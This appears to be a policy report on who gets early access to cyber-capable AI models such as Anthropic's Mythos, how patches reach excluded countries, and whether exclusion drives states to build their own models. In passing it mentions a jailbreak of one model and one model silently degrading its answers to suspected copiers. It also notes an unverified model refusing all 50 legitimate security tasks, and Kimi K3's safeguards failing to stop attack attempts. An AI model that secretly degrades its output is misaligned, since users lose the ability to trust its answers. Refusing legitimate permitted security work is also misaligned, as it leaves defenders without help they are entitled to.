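A list can be lawful and still be illegitimate, meaning that the people it affects have good grounds not to accept it. Five tests seem reasonable for a list that decides who can defend themselves first: whether those who draw it up publish the criteria, give reasons for decisions, allow appeals, avoid conflicts of interest and listen to the people affected. RUSI similarly asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what those excluded can do about it.

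The companies are moderately clear about their criteria. Both have described what they look for, but neither has published how it weighs its criteria against each other. RUSI also reports that some security researchers complain they don't understand what kind of access they have or how freely they can test a model.

The government does worse. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) found no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Even large American companies seem to have been unsure how to qualify, judging by The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. One of the main benefits a whitelist could have is leading companies to improve their security so that they qualify, but they can't do that without knowing the standard.

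Lutnick's letter of 26 June shows the kind of reasons officials have given so far. He wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", as Axios reported, and attached a list of approved organisations, which the government did not publish. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees. An Indian engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 at an approved American bank but not at a bank in Mumbai. There may be a good reason for this difference, such as better supervision at the American bank, but Lutnick did not give one in the letter.

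### Appeals

In a letter of 3 August, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration whether a company that disagreed with a restriction would get notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, a deadline for the decision and some form of appeal. The senators asked about affected companies, mostly developers. An organisation that wants to use the model has even less recourse, because the executive order gives it no enforceable rights and it may learn of the decision only through a refusal from Anthropic.

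There is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic lets an applicant appeal to someone outside the company, but an organisation refused by one can apply to the other. This remedy is crude, though it has worked at times. Europeans had OpenAI's models for most of the months they spent waiting for Mythos. If a single government office approves both companies' lists, an organisation it rejects loses this remedy too. That seems like a serious drawback of moving the decision to the government, and a proper appeals process would have to make up for it.

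Developers can go to court and sometimes win. On 27 August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The Pentagon had applied the label in February, so the ruling took about six months, roughly as long as the entire head start that defenders get from early access.

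### Conflicts of interest

Both companies have a commercial interest in who gets on their lists, because a favoured partner may become a large customer and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Reddie warns that such incentives don't necessarily match public aims. Amazon, for example, is a Glasswing partner that also invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power. An Amazon researcher reportedly found the Fable 5 jailbreak, which the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed on to officials. Amazon had little to gain from a ban on a product it sells, so this doesn't look like sabotage, but one privileged partner's report still led to everyone else losing access within days.

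The government's conflicts of interest are at least as bad. In the spring, it objected to the 70 extra organisations partly because Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve both them and the government. That concern may have been genuine, but the government was arguing as a customer against other customers while also claiming to protect the public. The NSA decides which models are covered and also searches foreign networks for weaknesses, so it has a reason to want some foreign defenders to get the best tools late. There is no public evidence that it has acted on this. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes.

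Political hostility may also have affected decisions. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. However, a divided appeals panel sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case on 25 September, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Both cases concerned the Pentagon's own supply chain, and neither settled why the Commerce Department acted. OpenAI's limits on GPT-5.6 came only two weeks after the order against Anthropic, which is some evidence that officials were worried about the technology and not just punishing Anthropic.

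The secrecy of the August framework also favours the companies that attended the White House's discussions, because they can design their next models and their security around rules that their competitors haven't read. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from those discussions. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) treats this favouritism as the central problem, and it is a good reason to publish the rules even for readers who aren't concerned about foreign hospitals.

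### A voice for those affected

Foreign defenders have had little say in either kind of list. European and Emirati officials, including Henna Virkkunen and Omran Sharaf, complained about the American controls over the summer. When the White House wanted American testers to see new models before Britain's did, the explanation Stan quoted was "because they're American companies". That reasonably explains why Washington can give the instruction, but not why people in other countries, who run the same software and face the same attackers, should have no part in the decision.

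Chatham House argues on more practical grounds that keeping the models from allies and foreign safety institutes leaves governments with less evidence and less trust in each other, both of which they would need in a shared emergency such as a financial crash. The frequent reversals make this worse, because an ally can plan around a strict rule more easily than around one that changes three times in a month.

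The EU has tried to gain a say through its AI Act, which lets the European Commission's AI Office demand information from developers, evaluate their general-purpose models and bring in independent experts to help. RUSI contrasts this published legal basis with the classified American threshold. The comparison is fair for inspection, but the right to inspect a model doesn't include the right to use it. An EU official could examine Mythos 5 under the act even if no European power company could use it to search its own software for flaws.

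### Secrecy, speed and elections

The administration's supporters have a reasonable argument for some secrecy. If the government published its threshold, a hostile state could learn which abilities worry US officials most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Thieves would also know whose accounts to steal if the names of trusted partners were public.

But neither point is a reason to hide the criteria for choosing partners. An attacker learns little from a rule that hospital-software makers with round-the-clock monitoring can qualify. The critics have mostly asked for this kind of partial disclosure. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to release the framework, but accepted that he might have to withhold some of it for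 national security or confidentiality. The Federation of American Scientists would keep the tests classified but have the government's standards agency publish criteria for choosing partners based on what they do. It would also let federally funded research centres check the NSA's work.

The secrecy is also hard to reconcile with a voluntary system. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Public pressure is one of the few ways to get companies to follow voluntary rules, and the public can't apply it without knowing what the rules are.

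The need for speed justifies the June letter better than it justifies what followed. If anyone could have used a newly released model to get dangerous exploits, officials could not have spent two months taking public comments. They could still have given reasons a few days later, set a date for the order to expire and let an independent reviewer look at the evidence. Instead, the Commerce Department and Anthropic spent 18 days negotiating in private. Urgency is an even weaker defence of the framework, which officials had 60 days to write and have had months to publish.

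The most persuasive reply is that elected governments have a better claim than companies to make these decisions. Axios reported that more than 60 allies of the president urged him in May to vet powerful models before release, and complained of "unelected elites" experimenting on the public. The companies partly agree. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a proposal for a federal framework that OpenAI published in June. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, though he wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

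This seems right when comparing American officials with American executives, because voters can remove a president who protects the wrong hospitals but can't remove Amodei. The claim would be much stronger if Congress had voted on the system. So far the system depends on an executive order that disclaims any power to license models and an export law that may not cover remote access. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress needs to write a proper framework if Washington is going to switch models on and off, and the five senators also asked for a statute.

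Even if a statute governed the list, only Americans, about 4% of the world's population, could vote for the legislators who passed it. An American election does little to justify a decision about whether a hospital in Lisbon or Jakarta can search its software for flaws before attackers do, although Anthropic's shareholders have no better claim to decide. Other governments could reasonably choose among their own hospitals if the US government gave them a share of the places on the list.

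## What happens to unpatched systems in the countries left out?

When Microsoft uses a cyber-capable model to search Windows for flaws, a hospital in Jakarta that has not been given early access still benefits, because it gets the same updates as a hospital in Ohio. Excluded organisations that mostly run well-known products and keep them updated have probably benefited on balance since April. Those that patch slowly have gained less, and owners of software that no chosen defender has a reason to examine have gained almost nothing.

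### How a fix reaches an outsider

Suppose a Cisco engineer uses Mythos to find a flaw in a widely sold router. Cisco confirms the flaw, writes and tests a patch, and publishes it for all customers at once, so a phone company in Nairobi can download it on the same day as one in New York. Someone at the Nairobi company then has to read the announcement, check that the update won't break anything, and install it on a quiet night. Until then, the company is a little less safe than it was before the patch came out, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw.

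Open-source fixes spread the same way, and some of them matter most in poorer countries. Anthropic's public disclosure dashboard (2026) lists a high-severity flaw in DHIS2, a health-data system from the University of Oslo that many health ministries in Africa and Asia use. The flaw let someone insert database commands into a search filter. Ministries didn't need a place in Glasswing for Anthropic to find the flaw, but those that run their own copies of DHIS2 have to update those copies themselves.

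Patches have come in unusually large batches this year. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and that one release from Palo Alto Networks had over five times the usual number of patches. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Microsoft broke its own record in three monthly releases in a row, and that its October release covered more than 1,400 flaws. An office with two IT staff can't test that many changes in a month. It has to guess which patches matter, while an attacker with a capable model can cheaply try to turn many of the flaws into exploits.

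### Software that no chosen defender examines

Small local suppliers write much of the software a country depends on, including tax software, hospital billing systems and the programs that connect rural banks. A supplier may have twenty programmers and no security specialist, and Glasswing's members rarely have a reason to search its code.

Obscurity has given such software some protection, because few criminals would spend weeks studying a billing program used in one province. That protection weakens as AI makes the work faster. Poireault reports that analysts at the credit-rating agency Moody's expect AI to make smaller and mid-sized companies more worthwhile targets.

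Old industrial equipment may stay unpatched even if its manufacturer is a large company that has early access to every model and finds the flaws. Moody's explained in *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (2026) that updates to the computers that run pumps and production lines need long testing and have to wait for a maintenance shutdown, and that older systems may get no updates at all. A utility that can't replace a twenty-year-old controller can only isolate it from the internet and watch it closely.

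Some organisations run well-known software but don't get its security patches. Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 10 in October 2025, and businesses that want further security updates have to pay a price that doubles each year. People with unlicensed copies often turn updates off because they fear Microsoft will detect the copy.

Trade restrictions cut others off from fixes. A company under American sanctions may be unable to renew the support contract that entitles it to them. Restrictions also affect which products the chosen defenders search. Huawei built a large part of Africa's mobile networks, but an American company that doesn't use Huawei's equipment has little reason to look for flaws in it.

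### How many flaws Glasswing has found and fixed

Anthropic's partners have found far more flaws in their own products than Anthropic has found by scanning open-source code. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that partners verified at least 129,000 flaws of all severities between April and July, and that open-source scanning added 5,500 up to October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. But these counts don't show how many flaws the partners fixed, and outsiders benefit only from fixes.

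The open-source figures cover more of the steps from finding a flaw to patching it. The table shows Anthropic's counts as of 2 November 2026, which include flaws found by its other Claude models as well as Mythos.

| Stage | Flaws | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 16% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% |
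| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 10% |
| Patched | 629 | 1.7% |
| Patch installed by users | No count | |

Maintainers had received only 1,862 reports that had been through outside review. Another 3,225 went directly to them without that review, in some cases because they had asked for all reports. So up to about 4,100 confirmed flaws had not reached the people who could fix them, though some of those were duplicates or already known.

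The best breakdown for serious flaws alone is from May, when outside reviewers had confirmed 1,094 open-source flaws as high or critical. By a slightly different count, Anthropic had reported 530 such flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Patches took two weeks on average, but that average can only include flaws that had been patched. Several maintainers said they were badly short of time, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

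In June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September, and called the result "a staggering failure".

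This criticism is partly right. Only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic has reported has been patched, and the reports do burden volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic's 94.2% accuracy rate covers only findings that outside firms had reviewed, so a maintainer who gets unreviewed reports should expect lower accuracy.

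But 217 is too low as a measure of Glasswing. It leaves out everything partners fixed in their own products, and Mozilla's 271 fixes in one version of Firefox exceed it. It also looks too low for open-source code, probably because the ledger is incomplete. Garrity had tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the number that the ledger marks as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard had shown 421 patches when he wrote *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) in September, so its count rose by about 200 in two months while the ledger's rose by 15. Garrity also read 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that repeats another of the company's own.

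None of these figures measures how many computers are safer. Anthropic warns that "patched" does not mean people have widely installed the patch. It has no count of installations, so a dashboard that reported 629 patches would look the same whether every health ministry had updated or none had.

### How long patching takes, and how soon attacks begin

Moody's used scans of internet-facing systems to study about 9,500 companies and public bodies whose debt it rates. Half of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting stopped appearing in the scans within 87 days, and half of the other flaws within 107 days. In a typical month of 2025, nearly 40% of the organisations had a known exploited flaw that had been visible for at least 45 days, and more than a quarter had one that had been visible for over a year.

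The American telecoms company Verizon found a faster median of 43 days in a different sample of more than 13,000 organisations, but that was up from 32 days a year earlier. CyberScoop reported that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38%. Exploited flaws had become the most common way attackers got in, accounting for 31% of breaches, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026).

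Attackers are getting faster. Moody's cites an average of 44 days from a flaw's publication to its first observed exploitation in 2025, down from 115 in 2024. Many attacks come sooner than that average. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) measures the time from publication to a flaw's appearance on the US list. The median was five days and the mean 28.5, because a minority of slow cases pulled the mean up. An organisation that patches once a month would be too late for more than half of these flaws.

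Most flaws are never exploited. Rapid7 counted 146 newly published serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, twice as many as in 2024 but still only 0.8% of the total. These figures all predate Mythos, so they may understate how fast attackers can now work.

Patching varies widely by region, and the differences don't follow alliances. Japan is in the G7 and has an American security guarantee, yet 85% of its non-financial companies had an exploited flaw that had been visible for 45 days or more, compared with 41% of its financial institutions. South Korea also did badly. In North America, Britain and the richer European countries, about a third of financial institutions had such a flaw, and Australia and New Zealand did best. Moody's thinks Japan's companies suffer from old systems, and that Australia benefits from strict financial supervision and a central body for sharing information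 about attacks.

There is less evidence on poorer countries. SecureWorld's *The Vulnerability Velocity*, a summary of the Moody's research, says firms in emerging markets are more exposed to unpatched flaws that attackers have exploited, often because they lack specialist staff. These firms are large enough to have a credit rating, so a provincial water company probably does worse.

### A worked example of exposure

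A system is exposed from the month attackers can exploit its flaw (A) until the month its owner fixes it (P). It is exposed for max(0, P − A) months, which is zero if the fix comes first.

Month 0 is April 2026, when Glasswing began. Attackers could download a model comparable to Mythos 5 in November, so A is at most 7. The three examples are a bank in Glasswing, an excluded bank that runs the same commercial software, and an excluded utility whose billing and control software comes from a local supplier.

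For the shared software, we assume that the vendor finds the flaw in month 1 and publishes a patch three months later, in line with the usual 90-day limit. We also assume that the included bank is well run and installs the patch within a month. The excluded bank takes 3.5 months, the Moody's median for flaws with no known exploitation.

In this scenario, nobody searches the utility's software for flaws until a capable open-weight model comes out in month 7. The utility then takes two months to find someone to run the model, the supplier takes four months to write and test a fix, and the utility waits another six months for a maintenance shutdown. These three durations are guesses.

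| System | Flaw found | Patch ready | Installed (P) | Exposure if A = 7 | Exposure if attackers learn from the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included bank, shared software | Month 1 | Month 4 | Month 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Excluded bank, same software | Month 1 | Month 4 | Month 7.5 | 0.5 months | 2 months |
| Excluded utility, local software | Month 9 | Month 13 | Month 19 | 12 months | 12 months |

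The last column accounts for what attackers can learn from the patch. If they need the 2025 average of 44 days to build an exploit from it, A for the shared software falls from 7 to about 5.5. The included bank still finishes in time, but the excluded bank's exposure rises from two weeks to two months. If attackers need only Rapid7's figure of five days, even the included bank would be exposed for almost a month, and the excluded bank for more than three months.

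The utility's defenders get a capable model on the same day as its attackers, so P is always A plus 12. Keeping such models from attackers for two years instead of seven months would delay the utility's year of exposure but not shorten it, because a head start only helps defenders who use it. With access in April, the same utility and supplier would have finished in month 12 and been exposed for five months.

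The example probably understates what the supplier could do alone. Anthropic says many generally available models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the subtlest. But an unverified supplier might be unable to check whether a flaw was exploitable. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes Anthropic's public models as blocking most cyber work. The Hacker News reported that in one test, Claude Opus 5.5 without verification refused all 50 security tasks at the first prompt, while the version for approved attack testers completed 34.

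The formula also measures opportunity, not damage. A system can be exposed for a year without anyone attacking it.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

In 2017 two attacks showed how much damage a flaw can do after its patch is out. Both used EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for the part of Windows that shares files between computers. The NSA had kept the flaw secret, reportedly for more than five years. After learning that someone had stolen its tools, it reportedly warned Microsoft, which published a patch on 14 March. A group called the Shadow Brokers put EternalBlue online a month later.

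On 12 May, WannaCry began to spread. It was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them, and also a worm, which copied itself between vulnerable machines without anyone clicking on anything. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts, which had to turn away ambulances and cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The British government later put the cost at £92 million. WannaCry also hit Telefónica in Spain, Renault in France, Russia's interior ministry, Chinese universities and petrol stations, and hospitals in Jakarta. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, slowed it the same day by registering a web address that the worm checked before running. Britain and the United States later blamed North Korea.

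Most infected machines ran Windows 7, for which a patch had been available for 59 days. Microsoft had also written a fix for the older Windows XP, but at first gave it only to customers who paid for extended support. It released the fix to everyone within a day or so of the outbreak. XP machines were a small share of the victims, so the initial restriction probably didn't matter much that time, but it is an uncomfortable precedent for protecting selected customers first.

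NotPetya followed on 27 June. It began with M.E.Doc, a tax and accounting program that most Ukrainian businesses used, and the kind of software that a global programme would overlook. Russian military hackers broke into the update servers of M.E.Doc's maker and used them to send customers malicious code. Once inside a company, NotPetya spread using two leaked NSA exploits, one of them EternalBlue, and passwords it collected from each machine. The passwords let it take over computers that had the March patch. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files by paying.

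The 2017 NotPetya attack targeted Ukraine, where it hit banks, ministries, hospitals and the radiation monitors at Chernobyl. It spread through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. Foreign companies with offices in Ukraine also used M.E.Doc, and the attack spread through their networks to other countries. The American drug company Merck lost about $870 million, FedEx's European business about $400 million, and the Danish shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. Maersk had to rebuild its network from a copy of its login records in Ghana, which survived because a power cut had taken the machine offline. The White House estimated total damage at more than $10 billion.

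Organisations patch no faster now than many did in 2017, when WannaCry and NotPetya struck. WannaCry came 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited, and NotPetya came after 105 days. At the median speed Moody's found for patching exploited flaws, more than half of vulnerable systems would still lack a patch after 59 days, and nearly half would after 105 days.

NotPetya also gives allied governments a selfish reason to care about excluded suppliers. A programme like Glasswing in 2017 would surely have included Microsoft and might have included Maersk. M.E.Doc's maker, with about 400,000 customers, would have had a weak claim compared with companies on which 100 million people depend, yet the attack spread through its servers did billions of dollars of damage in countries where it was unknown. Early access might not have prevented the attack, since the attackers exploited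 the company's poor security and not just a subtle flaw in its code, but a team testing its servers would have had a fair chance of noticing the weaknesses. Ukraine now has OpenAI's Daybreak, but multinationals have offices in many countries that don't, and those offices also have to file taxes with local software.

### What excluded countries have said

Public complaints about access, including Virkkunen's and Sharaf's, have come mainly from Europe and the Gulf. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) found that middle powers (countries with some influence that are not great powers) were "anxious about their cybersecurity". It used earlier crises to argue that these countries do better when they work together.

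Governments in Africa, Latin America and the poorer countries of Asia have been much less prominent in this argument, so there is little direct evidence of how they judge their own exposure. This doesn't show that they are indifferent, because governments complain most about access when they have people ready to use it. ENISA, for example, had staff who could start testing Mythos 5 as soon as it arrived. If SecureWorld is right that a shortage of specialists is often what slows patching in emerging markets, a health ministry there might ask for two more engineers before asking for a Mythos account.

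### Do outsiders gain more than they lose?

Supporters of Glasswing can reply that its benefits spread far beyond its members. Anthropic says that its first partners' fixes reduce risk for billions of people, and that most of the organisations it added in June provide critical infrastructure to many countries besides their own. It has since announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, and anyone can use the resulting fixes for free.

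The record of past attacks supports this. Moody's found that Microsoft's products account for nearly a quarter of the flaws on the US list of known exploited vulnerabilities, and that Apple, Cisco, Adobe and Google also feature heavily. All of these companies except Adobe were launch partners. An American agency keeps the list, so it is likely to miss attacks on local software such as a Peruvian payroll program, but many computers in Peru also run Windows.

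Exclusion may also harm defenders less than the test scores suggest. Mythos Preview's biggest lead over other models was in building exploits, which attackers need more than defenders do. Schneier denied that it was better than other models at finding flaws. If he was right, an excluded company with a good public model has missed very little. That seems too strong, since Anthropic's partners reported finding flaws ten times faster. Still, a supplier that has never scanned its code would learn a lot from a weaker model.

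In the worked example, which is only a rough guide, Glasswing cuts the excluded bank's exposure from 7.5 months to two. Without Glasswing, the vendor would have begun searching in month 7, found the flaw in month 8 and published a patch in month 11, and the bank would have installed it in month 14.5.

This assumes that attackers would have found the flaw themselves. If they wouldn't have, the patch reveals it to them and leaves the bank exposed for two months. So the bank gains on average only if attackers would have found more than about 27% of the flaws (2 divided by 7.5). For a bank that takes six months to install patches, exposure is 4.5 months with Glasswing and ten without it, and the threshold rises to 45%. An owner who never installs patches gets no protection from them and may be exposed to flaws that attackers would not have found.

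Nobody knows what share of the flaws one model finds another would also find. Models of similar ability searching the same code probably find many of the same flaws, and Anthropic's models kept rediscovering flaws they had already found, which suggests the share is fairly high for easier flaws. Those who patch reasonably promptly are therefore probably better off, but those who patch very slowly may not be.

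So far the feared wave of attacks hasn't come. Of the 442 published flaws Garrity credits to Anthropic, attackers are known to have exploited two, one in the publishing system Ghost and one in a small file-sharing server. In October, Moody's knew of no real attack on the scale of the failures AI companies had seen in their own testing. This is good evidence that the patches published up to then did little harm, but weaker evidence about next year, because for nearly all of that period nobody could download a model comparable to Mythos 5.

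In the example, the utility with local software is exposed for 12 months with or without Glasswing. In practice, the programme may leave it slightly worse off, because criminals who find Windows harder to break into will look for something easier. The country's banks and phones are probably still better off with Glasswing, so its government has a better case for objecting to the utility's wait until November than to the programme itself. Access in April would have cut the utility's exposure to five months.

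## Does exclusion push states to build their own models?

Exclusion strengthens the case for states to build their own models, but there is little sign so far that it has changed what they build. A government that had to wait until November for a capable model could decide to build its own to avoid waiting on an American company again. A sudden cut-off strengthens the case more for allies than for rivals. But China was catching up before Glasswing began, and American allies complained about the June order and then signed up for more American models. Most other countries can't afford to build their own, but they can download the models Chinese companies publish.

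### Building compared with relying on access

Let V be what a cyber-capable model is worth to a state, C the cost of building one, and q the chance that the state's access to a foreign model lasts. A state that builds ends up with V − C. A state that relies on a foreign supplier gets V if the access lasts and nothing if it doesn't, which is worth qV on average. So it should build if

V − C > qV

which is the same as C < (1 − q)V. Building makes sense when it costs less than the state expects to lose through refusals and cut-offs.

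Suppose the capability is worth €10 billion to an American ally with a decent AI industry, and building it would cost €3 billion, for a net gain of €7 billion. If the ally thinks there is a 90% chance that American access will last, relying on that access is worth €9 billion, so it doesn't build. If a cut-off lowers its estimate to 60%, relying is worth only €6 billion, so it builds. It builds only if its estimate falls below 70%. The table adds a rival and a small state, again with invented numbers (in billions of euros).

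| State | V | C | V − C | q before and after a cut-off | qV before and after | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0.9, then 0.6 | 9, then 6 | Relies, then builds |
| Rival | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0.05, then 0 | 0.5, then 0 | Builds either way |
| Small state | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.5, then 0.3 | 1, then 0.6 | Relies either way |

The cut-off lowers q for all three but changes only the ally's decision. The rival never expected access, so the cut-off doesn't affect its decision. The small state can't build its own model at a price worth paying, so it ends up worse off.

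The June order was close to the worst case for an ally's q, since for 18 days a German official had no more right to use Fable 5 than a Chinese one. The supplier can also lower q on its own. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* reports that just before the order, Anthropic apologised because Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to users suspected of trying to copy it. A ministry could reasonably worry that a model it uses might get worse without notice.

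The inequality leaves out at least two factors, one of which is spying. An intelligence agency that wants to break into foreign networks gets less than V from a hosted model, even if its access is perfectly secure, because the developer can see or block its requests. The agency therefore has a reason to want its own model weights however well Washington treats it.

The effect of exclusion is hard to separate from the effect of learning what these models can do. In April, Mythos Preview showed every government how much such a model could do, and most of them learned at the same time that they weren't getting it. If a state then starts building its own model, either fact could be the reason.

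### What Chinese models can do

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI tested it with CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing institute. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model and until then the strongest open-weight one. The table gives the results on AISI's 32-step network and on the test of exploits for Chrome's V8 engine. The American score on the V8 test comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

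| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Score on exploit test |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June) | 11 | 24% |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 17 | 32% |
| Best American models in July | 28.5 | 76.2% |

Kimi K3 scored 32% on the exploit test, which gives credit for partial progress such as triggering a crash, but it never ran code of its own choosing. The best American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On the network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

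Claude Opus 4.6, from February, had averaged 16 steps on the same network. By that measure Moonshot was about five months behind Anthropic, which is within AISI's general estimate of four to seven months.

The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the weak exploit results. If Chinese developers train partly on American models' answers, and those models mostly refuse to write exploits, the answers contain few exploits to learn from. That is plausible, but Moonshot soon overcame whatever had limited Kimi K3.

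In October Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on post-training, the later stage in which a developer rewards a model for completing practical tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on one test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Moonshot tried to limit K3.1 Pro's hacking skill by removing cyber-related material from its training data and practice tasks, because it did not want to publish weights that advanced the frontier of cyber capability. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The weakened version still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests on simulated networks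 with stronger defences than the old network, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

So the public model probably understates what Chinese developers can build. Moonshot had a stronger version to compare it with, and a Chinese intelligence agency that wanted a model would presumably ask for an unfiltered one.

China's leaders seem to have wanted an equivalent to Mythos. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the capabilities of models like Mythos worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions. But the worry it describes is about AI speeding up cyberattacks, and it does not mention China's absence from Glasswing. Beijing would have had nearly the same reason to want an equivalent if Anthropic had given nobody access to Mythos Preview.

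### Anthropic's estimate of 6 to 12 months

On 2 June Anthropic predicted that "many other AI companies" would match Mythos within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. The company had an interest in predicting a short timeline, since that was the main argument for Glasswing, but the forecast turned out to be about right or slightly too long.

Counting from 2 June, the forecast period runs from 2 December 2026 to 2 June 2027. K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, before that period began. This was about seven months after Mythos Preview and five months after Mythos 5, the model AISI compared K3.1 Pro with. OpenAI had needed much less time, since AISI ranked GPT-5.5 alongside Mythos Preview in the spring.

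The evidence so far gives less support to the word "many" in Anthropic's prediction, which runs until next June. AISI calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed the older 32-step network, but that test is easier, and some of the four may come from the same company.

The prediction about safeguards has come half true. Moonshot released Kimi K3 with safeguards that did not block attacks, and later published its weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms. Moonshot made a real effort to limit the danger with K3.1 Pro, but this lowered the model's score on Moonshot's own test by less than ten points, and someone with the weights and suitable data could try to train the missing skill back in.

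### China's draft export controls

China now has models that it wants to keep from others. On 16 October, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of controlled exports. The draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict the other 26. The banned technologies include AI that generates malicious code and keeps altering it, and the restricted ones include tools that use AI to search for vulnerabilities.

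The draft also restricts the core technology of large models. According to a Chinese magazine article, 荣's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), the draft covers a model that meets any of three conditions: its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, it has at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), or it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten.

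Most of these models are exempt anyway, because the draft excludes technology that is already public. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max qualify, but ERNIE 5.0 does not, because its developer has not released the weights. The draft also lets companies sell access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It mainly applies to companies that sell their technology to foreigners or install unpublished models on servers abroad.

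荣 traces this design to Manus, an AI agent that became famous in early 2025. Its makers developed it in China, moved to Singapore that summer, and in December agreed to sell the business to the American company Meta for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators ordered them to undo the sale in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. After this dispute, the Chinese government would want rules on selling AI technology abroad even if Mythos did not exist.

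The ministry called the revision routine and said that it did not target any country, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The state-run newspaper also quoted Cui Fan, an economics professor, who complained that certain countries hold back Chinese research while forcing Chinese companies to hand over technology. His complaint shows resentment of exclusion, but mostly of exclusion from research and trade over many years. The draft is good evidence that Beijing thinks its AI is worth protecting, but it gives little reason to think that Glasswing influenced the revision.

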